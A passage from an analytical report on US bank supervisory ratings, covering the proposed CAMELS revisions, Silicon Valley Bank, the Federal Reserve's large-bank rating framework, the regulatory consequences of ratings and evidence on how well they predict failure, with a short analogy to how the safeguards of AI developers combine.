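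Gould said in May that the proposal did not sufficiently address double counting in the management component, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026). The FFIEC seemed unsure about this, since it asked commenters whether the changes would effectively stop one finding from affecting several grades and whether keeping legal compliance in the management grade would count the same violation more than once. It also asked whether a management grade of 3 should be rare, and need extra justification, when every other component is satisfactory.

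The last premise is that the grade penalizes banks for poor paperwork. A bank can receive a 3 because its policies are out of date or its committee minutes are thin, and the 3 can keep it from making an acquisition. The FFIEC cited research in which downgraded banks increased their lending much less than others, and reasoned that if some downgrades were based on immaterial faults in process, the new text could allow those banks to lend more. The notice gives no estimate of how many downgrades were based on such faults, which is the most important figure for this argument.

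The paperwork complaint and the double-counting complaint call for different remedies, though critics tend to confuse them. A fault that is only paperwork does not affect the financial grades, so an examiner who includes it in the management grade counts it once, though perhaps too heavily. Double counting happens when a fault already affects the loans or the liquidity. The new threshold keeps paperwork faults from lowering the management grade, but it may make double counting worse. If a weakness has to produce material financial risk before it can lower the management grade to 3, the remaining management 3s will mostly go to banks where the same weakness is already lowering another grade. The management component would then give supervisors less new information.

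### The case for keeping it

Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argues that if regulators scrutinize management quality less, they will miss clear signs of future problems. The reasoning is that financial results lag behind lending decisions. A bank that doubles its lending on office buildings looks healthier at first, because the new loans earn interest immediately and few borrowers default in their first year. Its past-due rate also falls, because the new loans increase total lending before many of them become past due. If the bank relaxed its standards to grow, the losses may take several years to appear. By then the loans are on its books, and an examiner can do little except make sure the bank sets money aside for the losses.

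Weak controls, by contrast, can be found while the loans are being made. The examiner can see that the board keeps waiving its limit or that nobody independent is checking the files. Telling the bank to fix this costs little compared with the losses it might prevent. So far the argument is hard to fault, and the FFIEC accepted part of it when it listed the drawbacks of its own proposal. It acknowledged that managers might neglect practices that no longer affected their rating, and that delay in fixing a risk could raise the cost. It also thought it possible, though unlikely, that the new ratings would be less informative than the old ones.

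Most banks with imperfect controls do not fail, so the defenders' argument holds only if examiners can tell, while financial results still look good, which weaknesses will lead to losses. The FFIEC cites research finding that existing ratings are more informative about failure than balance-sheet figures alone. This gives the defenders some support, but the finding concerns the ratings in general and does not show that the management grade deserves extra weight.

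This is why the definition of material financial risk matters. Defenders could accept a threshold that counts a probable future loss, since they want examiners to look for such losses. The proposed definition of a composite of 4 is harder for them to accept because it requires "deficient" financial performance. The FFIEC explained that weak risk management without a visible financial decline or material financial risk would not support that grade by itself.

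### Silicon Valley Bank

Both sides cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The California bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. As its clients raised money and deposited it, its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of 2022, the bonds it meant to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, and its equity was about $16 billion. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit. On 8 March, it announced a loss on the sale of other bonds and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

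The Federal Reserve supervised the bank jointly with the state of California. The Federal Reserve's review, which Barr led and published in April 2023, found that examiners had rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, although they repeatedly noticed weak risk management. In the spring of 2022 they criticised its board oversight, risk management and internal audit, and that summer they lowered the management grade to 3. The parent company's separate governance grade, under the large-bank framework, was also poor.

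Examiners were slower to act on interest-rate risk. They noted problems with it in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating of 2 for sensitivity to market risk, but the bank failed before they did. In April 2022, after a model showed too much exposure, the bank's managers assumed that deposits would stay longer, which reduced the measured risk. Ortiz refused to accept the same kind of assumption at Alder Ford.

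The order of events helps the defenders' case. Examiners downgraded management about seven months before the bank failed, but never downgraded the component covering the risk that destroyed it. Anyone relying only on the financial ratings would have had less warning. Two of the factors that the FFIEC proposed to drop were also relevant. The bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, which is a failure of management depth and succession, and it had still not resolved supervisors' 2021 criticisms of its liquidity planning when it collapsed.

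But the warning did not come very early. Examiners still rated management satisfactory while the bank was tripling in size and buying the bonds, when a low grade might have changed what it bought. By the summer of 2022, when they lowered the grade to 3, most of the losses had already happened, and the lower grade did not cause the bank to protect itself in time.

Critics can point out that the decisive facts were financial and public. The bank published its unrealised losses, and its regulatory reports showed how much of its funding was uninsured. Examiners might have acted sooner if they had spent less time on the structure of the board and more on those two numbers. The proposal would help by explicitly directing examiners to consider how a long period of volatile rates would affect a bank's economic value and how its interest income is responding to current rates. But the 1996 text already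 let them grade interest-rate risk on much the same evidence, and they gave this bank a 2 for it.

If the threshold had applied in the summer of 2022, the examiners could have lowered management to 3 only by showing that the bank's weak controls had resulted in material financial risk. But they rated its main financial risk as satisfactory at the time, and a bank determined to keep its grade would have cited that 2. The examiners could have pointed to the losses on the bonds only if they had understood how dangerous those losses were, and the delay over the sensitivity grade suggests that they had not. Under the threshold, examiners would have to recognise a financial risk before lowering the management grade, but the grade is most useful when they have missed one.

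A single bank's case cannot show how often that happens, and most of the evidence about this case comes from an institution reviewing its own conduct. The review also blamed a shift in supervisory policy after 2018 for making examiners less assertive. That judgement about motives is more open to dispute than the dates on which grades changed. Starling, a company that works on culture and risk in financial firms, disputed parts of the review in reports published in 2026.

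## One composite number or separate grades for each component

Examiners can disagree about how much management should count towards a CAMELS composite only because CAMELS ends in a single grade. The Federal Reserve tried doing without a single grade for the largest banking groups when it adopted the large financial institution (LFI) framework in 2018. But the law still requires it to decide whether each group is well managed, so it needed a rule for combining the component grades. It relaxed that rule in 2026.

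### Three components and four grades

The framework covers American groups with $100 billion or more in assets and the US holding companies of foreign banks with $50 billion or more. In the third quarter of 2025, it covered 36 groups. It grades each group as a whole, while the banks inside the group still receive CAMELS ratings.

The capital grade covers both how much capital a group has and how well it estimates what it needs. The liquidity grade does the same for the group's ability to meet its payments. A group can therefore meet every legal minimum and still receive a poor capital grade because it plans badly. The governance and controls grade covers the board, the managers of each business line, independent risk management, internal audit and compliance with the law. For the eight most important American groups, it also covers their plans for recovering from severe stress.

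The Federal Reserve (2025) defines four grades for each component. A group graded Broadly Meets Expectations may have problems to correct, but they are unlikely to threaten its soundness. Conditionally Meets Expectations means the group has a material weakness that could put its soundness at risk, but that it can fix without a material change to its business, finances or controls. Deficient-1 means its future soundness is at significant risk and it can't fix the problem in the normal course of business. Deficient-2 means its deficiencies threaten its soundness now, or have already made it unsound.

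The Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institution Rating System; Regulations K and LL* (2018) explains that the older system for holding companies had five grades, but examiners rarely gave the largest groups a 1 or a 5. Some commenters asked for a "Strong" grade at the top of the new scale. The Federal Reserve refused because the grade would have had no consequences and might have suggested that it expected groups to exceed its standards. It had also proposed that groups should generally not hold the second-highest grade for more than 18 months. Banks replied that some repairs, particularly to computer systems, take longer, and the final version has no fixed limit.

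### Why the Federal Reserve dropped the composite

Under the older system, examiners graded a holding company's risk management, its financial condition and the danger its other businesses posed to its banks, then assigned a composite grade. Capital and liquidity, which became central to the supervision of large groups after the 2008 crisis, were only parts of the grade for financial condition. The newer system graded each separately, which made it easier for supervisors to communicate their view of them.

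Several commenters wanted a composite as well, because they thought it would give a fuller view of each group's health. The Federal Reserve answered that a composite was unlikely to add information and "could dilute the clarity and impact of the component ratings". This is correct if the composite is calculated from the three grades. But a composite that an examiner chooses freely can add information, because the examiner can consider how weaknesses affect one another. At Alder Ford, Lund chose a 3 because he thought weak management and risky office loans made each other worse, a judgement that three separate grades could not record.

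The Federal Reserve's *SR 19-3 / CA 19-2*, the 2019 guidance that implemented the framework, also removed the smaller grades that supported each component. As a result, a single governance grade summarises thousands of controls across many businesses. One significant deficiency in an important business line can be enough for a Deficient-1 in governance, even if the group meets expectations in everything else the component covers.

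### The rule that replaced it

A banking group is well managed by statute, and so free to make certain acquisitions, if it has a composite rating of 1 or 2, or an equivalent, and a satisfactory management rating "if such a rating is given". The Federal Reserve treats the three LFI grades together as the equivalent of a composite, so it had to decide which combinations of grades would count as well managed.

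Until January 2026, a banking group needed at least Conditionally Meets Expectations in every component to count as "well managed", so it lost that status if it received a single Deficient-1. The Federal Reserve reasoned in 2018 that a group could not be in satisfactory condition overall unless it was sound in each of the three areas. Banks called this rigid. The Federal Reserve replied that a grade of Conditionally Meets Expectations would warn them before a downgrade.

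Since 16 January 2026, a group can have one Deficient-1 and still count as well managed if its other two grades are Conditionally Meets Expectations or better. A group with two Deficient-1 grades, or a single Deficient-2, still loses that status. The Federal Reserve also stopped presuming that it would take enforcement action over a Deficient-1 and now decides case by case. The table applies both rules to three invented groups.

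| Group | Capital | Liquidity | Governance and controls | Well managed under the 2019 rule? | Well managed under the 2026 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder | Broadly Meets | Broadly Meets | Deficient-1 | No | Yes |
| Dunmere | Conditionally Meets | Conditionally Meets | Deficient-1 | No | Yes |
| Tolland | Broadly Meets | Deficient-1 | Deficient-1 | No | No |

Calder and Dunmere gain the same status, although Dunmere also has material weaknesses in capital and liquidity.

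### How much the new rule changed

Shortly before the change, Chaffee, Hewko and colleagues (2025) told the Federal Reserve's board in *Final Notice Adopting Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System* that 17 of the 36 large groups (about 47%) were not well managed. In June 2026, American Banker reported in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that roughly 80% were well managed, up from around 60% in 2025 and less than 40% in 2024.

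The new rule seems to account for only a small part of this rise. At the end of 2024, 23 of the 36 groups were not well managed, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), so 36% were. By the third quarter of 2025, still under the old rule, the share had risen to 53%. The Federal Reserve estimated that the new rule would make seven more holding companies well managed, but that four of those groups would remain restricted because of other ratings, mostly those of their banks. Adding the other three raises the share to 61%, which matches the Federal Reserve's figure of "around 60%" for 2025, restated under the new rule. If the Federal Reserve counted groups the same way each time, the later rise to 80% must come mostly from better grades.

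Those grades may have improved because the groups fixed their problems, or because examiners became more lenient. In autumn 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to focus more on direct threats to soundness and less on procedure and documentation, and examiners have since closed or downgraded some of their demands for corrections. Published totals aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

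The Federal Reserve's main argument for the change was that the old results looked implausible. Most large banking groups had ample capital and steady funding, yet supervisors considered many of them not well managed. In the second quarter of 2025, the groups not considered well managed had more capital on average than the others, by about 3 percentage points of risk-weighted assets. One commenter objected that Congress requires groups to be both well capitalised and well managed, as separate tests, because plenty of capital does not prove competent management. The objection is sound. The comparison shows only that examiners were marking groups down for something other than a shortage of capital, which is what the governance grade is for.

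### Barr's dissent

In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2025) explained the only vote against the change. In his example, which resembles Dunmere, a group could have material weaknesses in capital and serious deficiencies in cybersecurity, internal audit, money-laundering controls and consumer compliance, and the Federal Reserve would still call it well managed. He feared that such groups would expand before fixing their problems.

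The Federal Reserve answered that a group with one Deficient-1 would generally be robust enough overall to stay sound. This is more convincing for Calder than for Dunmere. Capital and liquidity can protect a group from the results of bad governance, because capital absorbs the losses and liquid assets pay out the worried depositors, but Dunmere's protection is weak. A rule that allowed a Deficient-1 in governance only when the other two grades were Broadly Meets Expectations would have separated the two cases.

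Barr also thought the change unlawful, because the statute requires a satisfactory management rating and he regards the governance and controls grade as one. The Federal Reserve says the framework has no management rating, since each component evaluates some part of management. Its 2018 comparison of the two systems partly supports Barr. The risk management grade counted as the management rating under the older system, and the comparison describes governance and risk management as central to the new governance grade. But according to the comparison, the capital and liquidity grades also took over part of the old risk management grade, which supports the Federal Reserve.

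The revised text removes the presumption of enforcement against groups that receive a Deficient-1, but it still requires them to correct the deficiencies in good time. Another of his criticisms, that the change removes the presumption that these groups must take corrective action, therefore goes too far.

He would have preferred a composite, which he considered a more moderate option. Several commenters had requested one in 2018, but none supported it when the Federal Reserve asked about it in 2025. This was probably because a composite in 2018 would have softened a rule under which one bad grade decided the outcome, while by 2025 banks were about to get a softer rule without a composite.

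### What each way of combining grades hides

Suppose the four LFI grades are numbered from 1 for Broadly Meets Expectations to 4 for Deficient-2. Calder's grades for capital, liquidity and governance are 1, 1 and 3; Dunmere's are 2, 2 and 3; and Tolland's are 1, 3 and 3. The table shows how four methods of combining the grades would rank the groups.

| Method | Calder | Dunmere | Tolland |
|---|---|---|---|
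| Worst grade | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of deficient grades | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Formula: capital 50%, governance 30%, liquidity 20% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

If the worst grade governs, as it did until 2026, a group can't make up for a serious weakness with strength elsewhere. But the result is the same whether the group has one weakness or three, so Tolland would gain nothing by fixing its liquidity alone. This method is also sensitive to mistakes. If examiners wrongly gave each sound component a deficient grade 5% of the time, independently, a group sound in all three would lose its status 14% of the time.

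Counting weak grades, as the 2026 rule does, reduces that figure to 0.7%, because examiners would have to make two mistakes at once. But the rule also ignores a single weakness that examiners have correctly identified, and, as Barr complained, it hides how close the other grades are to failing.

An average can hide a severe weakness in one component if the other grades are good. It also treats the steps between grades as equal. Dunmere and Tolland tie at 2.33 only because the step from Conditionally Meets Expectations to Deficient-1 counts the same as the step above it. If a Deficient-1 counted as 4 instead of 3, Dunmere would have 2.67 and Tolland 3.

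A fixed formula lets a bank calculate its own composite and prevents examiners from adjusting it. The HUMPS Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would move CAMELS towards one. According to a summary on the unofficial site congress.wiki, it would require objective criteria for each component and set each component's weight in the composite. It would also narrow or remove the management component and stop requiring a satisfactory management rating for a bank to count as well managed. A House committee approved it by 29 votes to 23. Its supporters have a point about consistency, since a formula would have given Ortiz and Lund the same composite if they had agreed on the components. But they disagreed on the components, and a formula would not resolve that unless the criteria for each component also did. A formula also hides a judgment about which components matter most. In the table,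 the heavy weight on capital gives Tolland a better score than Dunmere, although Tolland has two deficient grades and Dunmere has one. A reader who saw only the 2.0 would not know this.

Supervisors set the CAMELS composite by free judgement, which lets them consider both how weaknesses interact and any facts that fit no component. But the composite does not show the reasons behind it. The agencies had to study 25 years of their own ratings to learn that management had been the most influential component. The FFIEC's revised CAMELS keeps a composite set this way.

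### Safeguards that back each other up

The right method depends on how the graded components combine to cause harm, and different methods can give very different results. For example, an AI developer might have three safeguards that fail independently, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.3 over a year.

In one version, three safeguards each protect a different site that holds a full copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. A thief has to break into only one site, so the weights stay safe only if all three safeguards hold. The probability of that is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69. The risk of theft is therefore about 0.31, almost the same as the 0.30 risk at the weakest site.

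In the other version, the safeguards protect against a user who wants help building a weapon. One filter screens the request, the model is trained to refuse, and another filter screens the answer. The user succeeds only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.00003.

A grader who based the overall grade on the worst safeguard would fail both developers. That would be right for the developer with separate copies of the weights, but it would overstate the risk ten-thousandfold for the developer with layered safeguards. A grader who allowed one weak grade would pass both, including the developer with a nearly one in three chance of losing its model. The average failure probability, about 0.11, matches neither developer's risk.

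The two cases also call for different improvements. If the developer with three sites reduces the worst failure probability from 0.3 to 0.1, its risk falls from 0.31 to 0.12, while making one of the good sites ten times safer barely changes it. For the developer with layered safeguards, making any one layer ten times more reliable cuts the risk tenfold, so it should improve whichever is cheapest. A grade set by the weakest safeguard would push it to work on the weakest layer even when another is cheaper to improve.

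The figure of 0.00003 holds only if the layers fail independently, and real layers often share weaknesses. The same wording trick might fool both filters and the model. If there were a one in a thousand chance of something defeating all three together, the risk would rise to about 0.001, more than thirty times higher. An examiner should give credit for layers only if the developer has tested them against the same attacks and can show that they fail independently.

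Security, risk assessment and governance at an AI developer mostly resemble the three sites, because a serious failure in any one of them can be enough to cause harm. Good risk assessment does not help once someone has stolen the weights, since the thief can run the model without the developer's filters. Perfect security does not help if the developer misses a dangerous ability and releases the model to the public. If executives overrule a correct assessment, harm can still happen even if the other two components worked. Governance also affects whether the other two fail together, because managers who cut corners on testing may well do the same with security. The components overlap somewhat, as when a good board catches a careless assessment, but much less than a bank's capital and governance do.

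This suggests that examiners should grade the layered safeguards within a component as a set, so that one weak filter does not give a working system a bad grade. The worst component grade should then determine the overall result, as it did for large banking groups until 2026. The argument for allowing those groups one Deficient-1 was that capital and liquidity would compensate for it. That argument doesn't apply to an AI developer whose model weights are stolen, because money can't get them back.

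Under a rule of this kind, a single mistaken grade would seriously harm a developer. The Federal Reserve's Conditionally Meets Expectations grade reduces that problem by giving a group notice of a weakness and time to respond before a deficient grade takes effect. A rating for AI developers would need a similar grade, with a deadline that suits each problem, since replacing a filter may take days and securing a data centre may take a year.

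## What follows from a good or bad bank rating

A bank's rating has consequences because statutes and agency rules refer to it. Some consequences follow automatically from the rating, and others require an official's decision. The revised CAMELS may change which banks receive a 3, but most of the laws and rules that attach consequences to a 3 refer only to the number, so those consequences apply whichever version the examiner used.

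### What each composite grade triggers

The table lists the main consequences as of the end of 2026. The premiums are yearly rates in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for banks with less than $10 billion in assets and at least five years of deposit insurance.

| Consequence | Composite 1 or 2 | Composite 3 | Composite 4 or 5 | Automatic or discretionary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full examination | Every 12 months, or every 18 for qualifying banks under $6 billion | At least every 12 months | At least every 12 months, usually with extra visits | Minimum is automatic; extra visits are discretionary |
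| Deposit-insurance premium | 5 to 18 | 8 to 32 | 18 to 32 | Automatic |
| Federal Reserve loans | Normally primary credit | Normally primary credit | Normally secondary credit only; a statutory time limit at 5 | Mostly discretionary; the time limit is automatic |
| Mergers and branches | Faster processing if the bank meets other tests | Ordinary processing | Ordinary processing, with approval unlikely | Loss of the fast track is mostly automatic; approval is discretionary |
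| New directors and senior executives | No special notice | No special notice, unless the supervisor declares the bank troubled | 30 days' notice to the supervisor | Notice is automatic; rejection is discretionary |
| Severance pay for executives | No special limit | No special limit, unless the bank is troubled | Generally prohibited | Ban is automatic; exceptions are discretionary |
| Formal enforcement | Rare | Possible | Expected in most cases | Discretionary |

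The size limit for the 18-month interval was $3 billion until September 2026, when the agencies doubled it as a new housing law required. Sanneh reported in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (2026) that as many as 188 more banks may qualify. To qualify, a bank must also be well capitalised, have composite and management ratings of 1 or 2, and be free of formal enforcement orders, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026), a law firm's summary. A management rating of 3 therefore brings a small bank's next examination forward by six months, even if its composite rating stays at 2. Supervisors may examine any bank sooner than the schedule requires.

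The Federal Reserve lends to banks through its discount window. A bank with a composite of 1, 2 or 3 and adequate capital can normally get primary credit. One rated 4 or 5 can usually get only secondary credit, which costs half a percentage point more, and the Federal Reserve asks more closely how the bank will repay. Under a stricter limit that Congress added in 1991, the Federal Reserve generally may not lend to a bank rated 5 for more than 60 days in any 120 unless an official certifies that the bank is viable. This takes away emergency funding when a bank is most likely to need it, but Congress added the limit because the Federal Reserve lends against a bank's best assets. A failing bank can use the money to pay out its uninsured depositors, which leaves the FDIC with a larger loss when the bank closes.

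A composite rating of 4 or 5 also gives a bank the legal status of "troubled condition". The supervisor can then reject a proposed director or senior executive, and the bank generally can't pay a departing executive a "golden parachute" without official consent. These limits keep managers from taking money out of a bank they have damaged, but they can also make it harder to recruit people who might repair it.

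For mergers, the main automatic effect of a composite rating of 3 is delay. Under FDIC rules, a bank needs a composite of 1 or 2, among other things, to count as an "eligible" institution. Under a September 2026 proposal, the FDIC would generally decide an eligible bank's application within 45 days, compared with 90 or 150 days under standard processing, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Issues Proposal On Bank Merger Transactions* (2026). A low rating also counts against the application, because officials have to consider the managers' competence, but no rating alone determines the outcome.

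Formal enforcement, such as an order to stop a practice or raise capital, is the least automatic of these consequences. The 1996 text treats it as necessary for most banks rated 4, but an agency needs a legal ground for an order, and the composite rating is not one. The usual ground is an "unsafe or unsound practice". According to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026), the OCC and FDIC have since November 2026 defined this as conduct contrary to prudent standards that has materially harmed the bank, is likely to do so if it continues, or presents a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. By statute, an agency may also treat an uncorrected component rating of 3 or worse for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity as an unsafe or unsound practice. The statute's list omits capital, which has its own regime, and sensitivity to market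 risk, which had no grade when Congress wrote the provision in 1991.

### The premium at Alder Ford

Under a method adopted in 2016, the FDIC sets a smaller bank's premium with a statistical model that estimates the bank's chance of failing within three years, then applies a minimum and a maximum that depend on its composite rating. The current rates include a two-basis-point increase that took effect at the start of 2023 (FDIC, *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates*, 2022).

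Ratings affect the premium in two ways. The model includes a weighted average of the six component grades, with capital and management weighted 25% each, asset quality 20% and the other three 10% each. Each full point on that average adds about 1.5 basis points. The composite rating then determines the minimum and maximum premium.

Alder Ford has $800 million in assets and $76 million in tier 1 capital. The FDIC charges its rate on roughly the difference, $724 million, so one basis point costs the bank $72,400 a year. Suppose the model would set the bank's rate at 5.5 basis points if all its grades were 2.

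| | Ortiz (composite 2) | Lund (composite 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of components | 2.10 | 2.45 |
| Rate from the model | 5.65 | 6.18 |
| Minimum for the composite | 5 | 8 |
| Rate charged | 5.65 | 8 |
| Yearly premium | $409,000 | $579,000 |

Lund's rating costs the bank $170,000 a year more than Ortiz's, a little under 2% of its pre-tax profit. About $38,000 comes from his lower component grades. The other $132,000 comes from the minimum rate, which rises as soon as the composite moves from 2 to 3. With a composite of 4, the bank would pay at least $1.3 million. The FDIC applies a new rate from the date of the change, even mid-quarter, according to LegalFix's copy of the rule.

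This jump mostly affects banks with good financial ratios. A bank whose ratios put it at 15 basis points pays about that much with a composite of 2 or 3, because both ranges include 15. The minimum of 8 matters only when the model rates the bank as safer than its composite does. The jump therefore affects banks like Alder Ford that examiners have marked down largely on judgement.

Larger banks' rates come from a scorecard that also uses their component grades, but it sets no minimum tied to the composite. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting rates for small banks by two basis points and raising the size limit for that group to $30 billion, as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. If the cut applies equally to every minimum, the minimum rate for a small bank with a composite rating of 3 will still be three basis points higher than for one rated 2.

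### What a group loses with its "well managed" status

Losing "well managed" status matters most to a financial holding company, a banking group that has chosen to do business beyond ordinary banking, such as underwriting securities. The group and every bank it owns must be well capitalised and well managed, so a management rating of 3 at one bank can restrict the whole group, even if the group's own three grades under the LFI framework are good.

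A group that falls short can keep its existing businesses, but it needs the Federal Reserve's approval to start a new activity of this wider kind or buy a company that does it. This restriction is automatic. The group may also lose faster processing of its applications, and it can't use the statute that lets well-managed groups acquire banks in other states.

The group must also sign a 4(m) agreement, named after the section of the Bank Holding Company Act that requires it, within 45 days of the Federal Reserve's notice. The agreement commits the group to fix the problem, and the Federal Reserve may further limit its activities until it does. If the problem remains after 180 days, the Federal Reserve may order the group to sell its banks, or the group may give up the wider activities instead. But officials can extend the deadline, and a large group may need years to repair its computer systems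 or controls.

The final sanction may be mostly theoretical. In 2025, one commenter told the Federal Reserve that it had never revoked a group's status as a financial holding company, and argued that the Federal Reserve was therefore overstating the benefit of easing the rule. The Federal Reserve replied that "well managed" status matters separately. That is reasonable, because the limits on expansion apply immediately, and a bank may lose the chance to make an acquisition long before anyone considers a forced sale.

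Deficient-2, the worst LFI grade, also carries a presumption that the Federal Reserve will take formal enforcement action. Officials can decide otherwise, but they start from the position that they should act. A weaker presumption applied to Deficient-1 until 2026, and the Federal Reserve disclosed that it had sometimes taken no action under it because of the facts of the case.

### Prompt corrective action

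Prompt corrective action is a separate system that depends on a bank's capital ratios. Congress created it in 1991 to sort banks into five categories, from well capitalised to critically undercapitalised. A bank whose leverage ratio falls below 4%, for example, is undercapitalised. It must submit a plan to restore its capital, it faces limits on growth, and it may not pay dividends. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of assets or less, its supervisor must generally place it under a receiver or conservator within 90 days.

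The two systems can give very different results. Alder Ford's leverage ratio would still be a comfortable 9.5% if examiners gave the bank a composite of 4. The one connection between the systems is that an agency may, after a hearing, treat a bank as if it were one category lower because it is in an unsafe condition or has left certain low component grades uncorrected. The agency cannot use this power to treat a bank as if it were in the lowest category.

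Lawmakers tied consequences to a ratio instead of leaving them to officials' discretion because of what happened in the 1980s. More than 1,600 banks failed or needed assistance between 1980 and 1994, and hundreds of savings institutions also failed, at great cost to taxpayers. Supervisors had let many insolvent institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. The owners had nothing left to lose and insured depositors had no reason to leave, so some of these institutions took larger risks and lost more. An official who closes a bank immediately angers its owners and has to admit that earlier supervision failed, while the cost of waiting comes later and falls mostly on the insurance fund.

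In the 1991 law, Congress also required the FDIC to charge riskier banks higher premiums. The FDIC had charged a flat rate since 1933, so a reckless bank paid no more per dollar of deposits than a careful one.

Prompt corrective action can come too late because it relies on capital ratios, which show losses only after a bank has recorded them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system after the financial crisis in *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011). It found that every bank that had gone through the process because of low capital and failed since 2008 had caused a loss to the insurance fund. Relative to assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through the process. The audit recommended adding other triggers. Silicon Valley Bank was still well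 capitalised in its last regulatory reports because its capital ratios left out the fall in the value of its bonds. A rating can reflect such losses earlier, if an examiner is willing to lower it.

### Cliffs and hesitation

Small differences between examiners can have large effects when a bank is near a threshold. With Ortiz's grades, Alder Ford can wait 18 months for its next full examination, apply for faster processing of a merger and pay the lower premium. With Lund's, it loses all three benefits, although the two examiners saw the same files and disagreed by only one point on each of three components.

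Thresholds also change incentives. A bank with a secure 2 gains little from better controls, while a bank close to a 3 has a strong reason to argue about every finding. The 2026 rule for large groups moved the threshold from one Deficient-1 rating to two. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that groups may have slightly less reason to fix a single deficiency, but argued that they will still want to avoid a further downgrade.

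An examiner who knows these consequences may think that a bank deserves a 3 but that blocking its merger would be excessive, and so give it a 2 and list the problems in the report. This keeps the penalty proportionate, but colleagues who see only the grade will think the bank is sound. Heavy consequences can also slow a justified downgrade, because examiners expect a challenge and gather more evidence first. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found delays of this kind, although it attributed them more to pressure from above and a cautious culture than to the consequences of the grade.

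There is little evidence of how common such hesitation is, because outsiders cannot see the grades that examiners considered and rejected. It evidently did not protect most large groups, since nearly two-thirds of them were not rated well managed at the end of 2024. Hesitation may matter more at the boundary between ratings of 3 and 4, where a small bank legally becomes troubled.

### Does strict supervision reduce lending?

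The Federal Reserve compared large groups before and after they lost "well managed" status between 2020 and 2025. Their assets grew by about 3.5% in the year before the downgrade and 1.1% in the year after, while groups that were well managed throughout grew by about 6.7% a year. Lending followed the same pattern. But the downgraded groups were already growing about half as fast as the others before the downgrade, so their existing problems may explain part of the later slowdown. The Federal Reserve acknowledges this and adds that fixing the problems could also have slowed their growth.

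Older research on ordinary banks found small effects. Berger, Kyle and Scalise (2001), in *Did U.S. Bank Supervisors Get Tougher During the Credit Crunch?*, tested whether supervisors became harsher between 1989 and 1992 and more lenient during the boom that followed. They found modest support for both, but these changes altered lending by no more than 1% of bank assets.

Strict supervision can also increase lending. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2024) studies savings institutions that moved to stricter supervisors after Congress abolished their old one, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Their small-business lending then rose by roughly 10%, mostly where they had plenty of capital. Granja and Leuz's explanation is that the new supervisors made the institutions correct weaknesses in management and lending practices. However, the study measures the effect of changing supervisors,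 not of receiving a lower grade, which also brings restrictions and higher premiums.

Slower growth is not always harmful, either. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size while its management was rated satisfactory, and a downgrade that slowed it in 2020 or 2021 would have appeared in such figures as lost growth.

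## How well ratings and statistical models predict bank failure

A low rating costs a bank money and restricts what it can do, which is hard to justify unless banks with low ratings are more likely to fail. Outsiders cannot check this because the ratings are confidential. Economists with access to the records have found that ratings identify most failing banks in the year before they fail but are much less predictive before that.

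### Ratings in the last year before a failure

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) matches the confidential ratings of about 10,000 US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023 with the banks' public quarterly reports and the FDIC's list of failures. About 550 of the banks failed. In the year before failure, 70% of the failed banks' composite ratings were 5 and 17% were 4. Only 7% were 1 or 2, compared with 89% across the whole sample. About 30% of banks rated 5 failed within three years, compared with about 6% of those rated 4 and almost none of those rated 1 or 2.

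Ratings may predict failure partly because they repeat what anyone can read in a bank's accounts. Correia and his co-authors therefore compared ratings with a model that uses only public figures on profits, reliance on expensive deposits and loan growth. They scored each on how well it ranks banks by risk. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that banks that later fail always rank as riskier than banks that survive. The table gives the scores for forecasts that use only data from earlier years.

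| Failure occurs | Ratings | Public figures | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In two to three years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In four to five years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

At one year, the scores are all so high that they barely differ. Another measure, better suited to rare events, depends on how many of the banks a method flags go on to fail. By that measure, ratings score 0.190, public figures 0.176, and the two together 0.324. The large gain from combining them is good evidence that examiners know something that isn't in the public figures.

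The comparison is biased in both directions. A bank usually fails because its supervisors decide to close it, so the rating of 5 and the closure may reflect a single judgement by the same officials, which makes ratings look more predictive than they are. But examiners also make banks correct their public reports, so the public figures already include some of what examiners found. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported equity downwards. Examiners may also prevent a failure by warning of problems, in which case the low rating counts as a mistake.

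The evidence is also mostly about small banks. *Beyond CAMELS ratios*, a paper proposing a new screening method, counts 556 insured institutions that failed between 2002 and 2025, more than 90% of which had less than $10 billion in assets. Very few giant banking groups have failed, so these results can't show how well examiners would predict trouble at one.

### Fast growth and the longer view

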